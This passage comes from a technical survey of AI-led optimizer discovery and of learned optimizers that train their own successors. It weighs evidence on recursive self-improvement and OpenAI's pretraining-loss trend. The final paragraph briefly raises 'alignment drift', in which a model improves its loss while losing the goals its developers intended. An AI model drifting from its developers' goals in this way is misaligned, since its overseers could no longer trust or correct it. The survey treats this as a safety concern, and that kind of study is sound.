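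The agent in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) tried to improve on a stronger baseline, Muon. It changed one thing per experiment and found that normalizing the momentum before orthogonalizing it helped. The Newton-Schulz iteration runs for a fixed number of rounds, and it gets closer to the intended result when the singular values start out more nearly equal. The agent's best version was about 5% better than Muon and 8% better than AdamW, and a version that used no more memory than Muon kept nearly all of the gain. If these are percentages of perplexity, the exponential of the loss, then 5% is a drop of about 0.05 in the loss, more than Muon's lead over AdamW in the earlier 760-million-parameter comparison. The idea was not new, since the agent itself identified three papers that had each added a form of normalization to Muon.

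*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agents to writing short programs in a special-purpose language. One agent proposes a hypothesis, a second turns it into programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The compiler rejects a program before any training if, for instance, it applies a matrix operation to a list of biases. If the search keeps failing in the same way, the agents can add a small new operation to the language.

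Their best find, RS-MR, normalizes the rows of an orthogonalized update and then weakens or strengthens it block by block. It beat Muon consistently on the team's own language-model benchmark and used nearly as little memory. AdamW still trained the embeddings and biases, as it does with Muon. The team chose RS-MR after longer runs, although another candidate had looked better in short tests. Lion's developers filtered their programs on larger tasks for much the same reason.

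The team's own benchmark is less convincing than one that many people have already tried to beat, such as the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, where entrants have tuned the baselines for that exact model and dataset. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that the track's tuned version of Muon reaches the target loss of 3.28 in 3,325 steps. The paper starts its agents from this version so that they can't gain much by adjusting settings alone.

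In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the speedrun's GPT, which has 162 million parameters by their count, in four settings for which nobody had tuned a recipe: Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and the original English text with a quarter of the usual batch size. In their system, OPAL, a language-model agent monitors a single training run and rewrites the optimizer's code as the run proceeds. It can respond to a sudden jump in the loss or give one group of weights a different rule. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the speedrun's leaderboard in all four settings. The five recipes included AdamW, Shampoo and the tuned Muon.

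A test on Amharic allows a closer look at where the gain comes from. Bai and colleagues started from a published recipe for small language models and measured how many bits the trained model needed, on average, to encode a sentence:

| Training recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Published recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the published recipe | 81.11 |
| Published recipe with a tuned learning rate | 80.89 |
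| OPAL, starting from the tuned recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL saved 2.37 bits in one run, but a plain search over learning rates saved 2.59. Once the learning rate was tuned, OPAL saved only another 0.16 bits. The agent was therefore mostly tuning hyperparameters, which is still useful to someone who can do only one run.

OPAL also improved image generators. It reduced a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones from 2.18 to 1.83 on a model whose official recipe uses AdamW, and from 3.39 to 3.19 on one that uses a variant of Muon. Researchers seldom tune the optimizer for such models, as Bai and colleagues point out, so these baselines probably left more room for improvement. OPAL produces no reusable formula. Each run starts without anything learned from earlier runs, and the user pays for the agent's tokens every time.

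Agents that can edit all of the training code often leave the update rule alone. After 101 experiments, the agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) had raised Muon's learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0028, reduced AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.04, added a normalization step to the attention layers, gradually relaxed the limit on gradient size, and increased the number of layers from 12 to 14. In *AutoScientists* (2026), separate teams of agents worked on the architecture, the schedule and the optimizer of a small GPT. After 50 experiments, changes to all three had together lowered its loss by 2%, from 0.998 to 0.9777 bits per byte of text. A single agent that continued from that point made no further progress.

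The clearest gain on a frontier model came from a faster matrix-multiplication routine, which does not affect the weight updates. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs, had sped up the routine by 23%, which cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

### What the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss can and can't attribute

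The leading laboratories may be making much larger gains internally. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its base models' loss, which measures how well they predict unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wanted to establish this loss as a common measure on which developers could base safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and has fallen by 14% a year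 since.

The fit relates loss only to release date, so it can't show whether optimizers, AI-led research or anything else caused the change. When he published Anthropic's own curve, Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so that cause can be ruled out. But the curve still combines the effects of model size, computing power, data, architecture and the optimizer.

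OpenAI's best-known statement on AI-led research is a forecast. According to Lorica's summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which is too late to explain a fall that began in early 2026. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), also reports OpenAI as saying that Codex, its coding agent, has already contributed to insights about pretraining, but that is a much smaller claim than inventing a better optimizer.

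Ordinary human research could account for much of the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it could then make several quick increases in size. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

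The shape of the curve is consistent with that account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The post also mentions doubts about the measurement, because the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alters the loss per token unless corrected for.

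Evidence from public models suggests that optimizers usually contribute little to pretraining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on selected pairings of the typical training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while changes to the model and its training reduced it by a factor of 3.7, an efficiency gain of about 24% a year. The second factor includes architecture, starting weights, schedules and hyperparameters as well as the optimizer. The runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, so the balance could be different at OpenAI's scale.

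### Formulas compared with neural rules

Lion is the best-tested formula from a machine search, and VeLO and Celo2 are the natural neural rules to set beside it.

| | Lion | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to find the rule | About 100 TPU-months | About 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Averages stored per weight | 1 | 4 | About 4 |
| Settings the user must choose | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | Length of the run | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay |
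| A large language model it has trained well | 7 billion parameters | 355 million | 1.3 billion |

Searching for a formula does not necessarily take less compute than meta-training a learned optimizer. Meta-training a few hundred parameters can follow an estimated gradient, while a search over programs gets only a score from each candidate. Celo2, a learned optimizer, took far less compute to find than Lion, which came from a program search, though Celo2's developers could start from a decade of research on what to put into the network.

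Once the search is over, an optimizer written as a formula takes less computation to run than one that uses a neural network. Lion needs only a few simple operations per weight, fewer than Adam, and adds nothing to the time per step. VeLO's small network needs hundreds of operations per weight and can slow training noticeably, even with PyLO's faster code. Muon-like formulas such as RS-MR need extra matrix multiplications, but Celo2 needs them too, in addition to running its network.

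A formula is also easier to inspect. The limit on Lion's weights follows from three lines of algebra, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed a separate study to find momentum and clipping inside recurrent optimizers. A readable rule is easier to repair too, as happened with SOAP. These benefits shrink as formulas get longer, and a program like OPAL's, which keeps changing during the run, is readable line by line but hard to analyze as a whole.

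Lion's steps have a fixed size, so unfamiliar gradients can't make them explode, whatever the model's size. Celo2's rescaled steps have the same protection. Lion's speed advantage, however, largely disappeared on language models once researchers tuned AdamW properly. A short formula can't memorize the tasks used in the search as a large network might, but the search can still pick a formula that happens to suit those tasks. Both formulas and networks need tests on larger models before anyone relies on them.

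Adoption has depended on more than readability. Lion takes a few lines of code, uses less memory than AdamW and has worked at 7 billion parameters, yet the developers of today's leading open models chose AdamW or Muon. Switching to Lion requires retuning the learning rate and weight decay, with little or no gain in speed. Muon required more engineering but spread much faster because it trained models better.

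## Whether learned optimizers can improve themselves

Adam usually updates a learned optimizer's parameters $\theta$ during meta-training, but another learned optimizer could do this instead. If it trained an optimizer better than itself, the new optimizer could then train the next one.

Let $\hat g_k$ be the estimated gradient at update $k$ of meta-training, and $U$ a learned update rule with parameters $\phi$. Each update is then

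$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - U(\text{features of } \hat g_k;\ \phi)$$

Researchers have either taken $\phi$ from an optimizer that had finished its meta-training or copied it from the optimizers still in training. In the second case, every improvement also changes later updates. Both are hard tests of a learned optimizer, because the gradients usually come from evolution strategies and are very noisy.

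### A trained optimizer in Adam's place

In 2020, Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, none of which resembled training an optimizer. They then used it instead of Adam to train new, randomly initialized optimizers. They compared it with Adam at the learning rate from their main meta-training and at a higher rate that worked best over 10,000 updates. Over that many updates, the learned optimizer reduced the meta-loss about as efficiently as Adam.

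Metz and colleagues compared a learned optimizer that trains itself with the first self-hosting compiler, which could translate its own source code into machine instructions. The analogy also suggests a limit to self-improvement. A compiler that produces faster programs becomes faster when it compiles itself, but compiling the same source again normally gives the same program.

The learned optimizer made no progress until the team clipped each gradient entry to between −0.1 and 0.1, as they already did with Adam. After 10,000 updates, the length of the runs in its own meta-training, the new optimizers it was training got worse and then diverged.

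### Starting from random optimizers

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did without Adam from the beginning. They started with ten learned optimizers that had random parameters, and let them train one another:

1. The program chooses at random which optimizer trains which.
2. About every three hours, it tests two of the optimizers on 100 tasks. It keeps the parameters of the better one and the choice of optimizer that trained it.
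3. Half the time, it then assigns a different trainer from the group. One time in ten, it also changes how many steps of inner training go into each gradient estimate.

At first the learned optimizers diverged or learned slowly. After some days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks, and eventually they beat Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. Meta-training sped up as the optimizers improved, which Metz and colleagues called a "positive feedback loop".

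Some acceleration was inevitable, because a competent optimizer trains far better than a random one. It matters more whether the acceleration continues once the optimizers are as good as Adam. The experiment doesn't show this, because it compared the ten optimizers with Adam only at training ordinary networks, not at training optimizers. It also tested them only on the kinds of task they were trained on.

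Self-training didn't save compute either. Ten days on 500,000 CPU cores is about 13,700 core-years, while the 2020 optimizer took about 5,000.

### VeLO as a trainer of optimizers

The VeLO team made the largest attempt, in 2022. VeLO had an advantage over the 2020 optimizer because some of its meta-training tasks involved training small learned optimizers. The table summarizes the tests in the VeLO paper.

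| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimizers for a single task, with gradients from evolution strategies (three tests) | Matched or beat tuned Adam in two, diverged in one |
| Small optimizers for a single task, with gradients from backpropagation (five tests) | Matched or beat tuned Adam in all five, but less stably |
| A small per-weight network, on four sets of 8-by-8 images | Matched tuned Adam |
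| VeLO's own design, on the same images | Unstable with a batch of 32, more stable with 128 but behind tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, with the full meta-training setup | Diverged after about 500 updates |
| The 2020 optimizer's design, with the full setup | Kept improving over three days |

The two full-scale tests each used about 4,000 machines. Before it diverged, the new copy of VeLO at best matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks. The original VeLO was faster than tuned Adam on all 83 tasks in its main test. The only full-scale second generation was therefore worse than the first, though it had trained for little more than a day.

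Metz and colleagues suspected that VeLO's design, in which one network generates the weights of another, was too different from anything VeLO had learned to train. The success with the older design supports this. Noise may also have contributed, since a larger batch had made meta-training more stable in the small test. The team lacked the resources to investigate further.

They concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published another attempt on that scale. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to meta-train ELO's optimizers, with Adam or Muon as the teacher.

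A smaller attempt would now be easy. Meta-training Celo2 takes 4.5 GPU-hours. If a learned optimizer could do the meta-training in no more updates than a hand-designed one, ten generations, each trained by the one before, would take about two days on a single GPU. Nobody seems to have published that experiment either.

### Self-training without gradients

A different kind of learned optimizer has trained itself successfully, though on a small scale. Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, worked with rules that use no gradients. Such a rule samples $N$ candidate solutions $x_j$ around a center $m$, scores them, and moves the center towards the better ones:

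$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\, m_t + \alpha_t \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{t,j}\, x_j$$

In their version, a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters sets the coefficients $w_{t,j}$ and the learning rates $\alpha_t$.

The network trained itself by starting with random parameters and searching for better ones. It generated variations of itself, and a program scored each variation by how well it minimized a set of test functions. The network used those scores to move the center of the search. Whenever a variation beat the previous best score, it replaced the network running the search. At first this was little more than random search that kept the best result, but the search improved as the network did.

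Lange and colleagues compared self-training with two other trainers: CMA-ES, a standard hand-designed method, and a frozen copy of a network they had already trained. The frozen copy raised the score fastest, but the network it produced failed on simulated robot-control tasks, while the networks trained by CMA-ES and by self-training worked. Lange and colleagues speculate that self-training prevents overfitting because the network has to solve the test functions and also keep improving itself. But CMA-ES avoided overfitting too, so the experiment shows that self-training can work without showing that it beats a good hand-designed trainer.

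*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) removes the separate trainer. It describes a network whose weights also determine their own changes. From an input $x_t$, the weight matrix computes an output $y_t$ and three other quantities:

$$y_t,\, k_t,\, q_t,\, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\tanh(x_t)$$

The vectors $k_t$ and $q_t$ determine the update that turns $W_{t-1}$ into $W_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets its size. A scheduling rule gives more running time to versions of the network that perform better. People wrote that rule, and the network can't change it.

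Whether a process counts as recursive depends partly on how much of it the definition requires to change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an ordinary learned optimizer does not alter the meta-training that produced it, because designers fix that procedure in advance. It calls a system recursive only if the improvement process can act on itself. The ten optimizers of 2021 come closer to this than VeLO or Celo2, because their trainers improved along with them, but people still chose the tasks, the gradient estimator and the rule for picking winners.

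### Agents that learn from earlier runs

The latest attempt at recursive improvement uses language models instead of small neural update rules. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) started from an agent much like OPAL's, which could rewrite the optimizer's code at up to 20 points in a run. It added a second agent that studies earlier runs and revises the first agent's starting prompt, playbook of procedures, and library of tested code. Over five generations, the second agent produced 20 revised versions of these materials.

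The score is the improvement over each task's original recipe, divided by the normal variation between runs of that recipe. The table gives average scores with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent.

| Version of the first agent | Three tasks used to evolve it | Three other machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no playbook | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| Best after generation 1 | 11.49 | 9.75 |
| Best after generation 3 | 13.91 | 7.51 |
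| Final version | 14.33 | 8.23 |

Scores kept rising on the three tasks used for evolution, but on the other tasks they peaked after one generation and ended lower than they started. Lu and colleagues link this to the playbook's contents. The first generation mostly added general advice, such as lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, while later generations recorded recipes that suited those three tasks. Learned optimizers can specialize in their meta-training tasks in the same way.

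The scores also make the gains look larger than they are, because repeated runs of the original recipes differ very little. On a language model with 34 million parameters, the original recipe reached a loss of 4.480, the agent with the fixed prompt 4.332, and the final version 4.307. About 86% of the improvement therefore came from using an agent at all, before it had accumulated any experience.

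Much of the accumulated experience was about using methods that people had already invented. Across all models and tasks, agents with the fixed prompt used orthogonalization, as Muon does, in 35% of the optimizers they wrote, while the evolved agents used it in 79%. Weaker models had more to gain from this advice. On six unfamiliar tasks, three of them physics equations, GPT-5.5's average score rose from −0.36 to 3.11, while Opus 5.5's fell from 5.22 to 4.87.

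The recursion was also limited because the language models' weights and the second agent's instructions never changed. The system improved its optimizers and its advice about them, but not how it produced that advice. Lu and colleagues note that they would need another experiment to show that building on earlier versions works better than making the same number of independent attempts.

### The argument for slow self-improvement

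The record suggests an argument against rapid self-improvement by this route. It is a reconstruction, since none of the optimizer papers discussed here makes it in full, and in 2021 Metz and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They expected positive feedback loops to bring faster progress than hand-designed methods. The argument runs:

1. To improve its successors through learned weight updates, an AI needs an update rule that works on models larger than those the rule was trained on.
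2. Learned update rules have transferred poorly to larger models.
3. Where they have worked, their gains over well-tuned hand-designed optimizers have been small.
4. Self-improvement through learned weight updates will therefore be slow.

The first premise is true if each successor is larger and full-scale meta-training takes too much compute. But a successor could be the same size and better trained. If it is another learned optimizer, it can stay tiny, and the update rule has to handle noisy gradients and long meta-training runs rather than size. The 2020 optimizer failed on long runs, and VeLO failed when training its own design, so keeping successors small doesn't remove the difficulty.

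The second premise was more convincing in 2022, when VeLO did worse on models above about 500 million parameters, than it is now that Celo2 has trained a model with 1.3 billion. But Celo2 relies much more on hand-designed parts than VeLO did, and it performed worse than Muon at that size even with ELO's longer meta-training.

For the third premise, the evidence on ordinary training is fairly strong. Rezk and colleagues found no consistent advantage for VeLO, and Celo2 practically tied with Muon. But self-improvement depends on how much each generation improves on the one before, and comparisons with Adam or Muon don't measure that. Apart from the VeLO team's brief attempt, there is almost no evidence about these gains.

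One reason to doubt the conclusion is that meta-training now takes much less compute. VeLO used about 2.9 million chip-hours, while Celo2 used 4.5 chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times less if we ignore differences between the chips. Researchers can therefore test many more designs. Moudgil and colleagues expect more data and compute to improve Celo2 further, and nobody has yet tried its design with a compute budget close to VeLO's.

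But self-training is also less useful now that meta-training takes less compute. An optimizer that trained the next Celo2 twice as fast would save a little over two GPU-hours. The main limits on learned optimizers have been their design and the choice of meta-training tasks, and a faster trainer changes neither. Faster training would matter more if researchers returned to meta-training on large models, where each update takes a lot of compute.

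Another reply is that few people have tried. The direct evidence is a handful of experiments, and after VeLO much of the work on learned optimizers came from one small group of collaborators. Two short runs on 4,000 machines are weak evidence of what years of sustained work might achieve. But researchers may have moved on because the results were disappointing; laboratories adopted Muon quickly once it worked. Laboratories could also have made progress on learned optimizers without publishing it.

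The most important reply is that AI can improve training in other ways. Language-model agents already tune hyperparameters, write new update formulas and speed up training code, and none of this requires a neural update rule that transfers to larger models. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only one route to self-improvement and doesn't extend to AI research in general.

### Ten rounds of improvement

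How far a loop of this kind could go depends less on the first gain than on whether the gains persist. If round $k$ makes training faster by a fraction $g_k$, the total speedup after $n$ rounds is

$$S_n = (1+g_1)(1+g_2)\cdots(1+g_n)$$

The table starts from an invented first gain of 20% and compares three patterns.

| Rounds | Every gain is 20% | Gains of 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on | Gains that halve each round |
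|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.75 | 1.46 |

After two rounds, the total speedup is 1.44 with constant gains and 1.32 with halving gains, a difference that a poorly tuned baseline could easily hide. After ten rounds, constant gains have made training about 6.2 times as fast, while halving gains have leveled off near 1.5. The halving gains add up to at most 0.4, and since $1+g \le e^{g}$, their total speedup can never exceed $e^{0.4}\approx 1.49$. In the middle column, each gain is 20% divided by the round number. That speedup has no upper limit, but it would take about 6,000 rounds to reach 6.2.

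Suppose the first round takes a month and each speedup shortens the later rounds in proportion. With constant gains, ten rounds would take five months, and any number of rounds would fit into six. This assumes that everything in a round gets faster. If each round also included a week of tests that didn't speed up, ten rounds would take more than seven months, and every further round would add at least a week.

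Steady gains of about 20% are plausible in themselves. Patel and Han estimated that changes to language models and their training brought gains of about 24% a year, but those gains came from many kinds of change across a whole field. A learned optimizer that trains the next one can only change its weights. It can't add a better architecture or a new idea such as orthogonalization when the old approach stops producing gains, so its gains are more likely to shrink. No published experiment has run enough generations to test this.

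### Does an AI have to understand its weights?

An AI does not necessarily have to understand its own weights to improve them, although some doubts about self-improving AI assume that it does. In ordinary training, SGD improves a network with billions of weights using only the gradient, with no representation of what any weight does. Celo2's update rule applies the same 313 parameters to almost every weight and has no information about that weight's role in the model's behavior. The self-trained networks of Lange and colleagues used only scores, without even a gradient.

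Learned optimizers do, however, need a loss or score that indicates whether a change helped, and meta-training needs many such measurements. Understanding might be necessary for something these experiments did not attempt, such as an AI editing a few of its own weights to gain a particular skill without further training. It could also reduce the number of trials, since someone who knows why a change works has less need to test it at every scale.

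Understanding an improvement also helps developers know what else it has changed. A model's loss can fall because it predicts better, even if it has lost the goals or habits its developers wanted. In 2020 Metz and colleagues mentioned a suggestion that learned optimizers could cause "alignment drift", in which a very capable AI behaves differently from how its creators hoped. They did not consider this an immediate danger from their own optimizer, but thought it would deserve attention as learned optimizers became more powerful.
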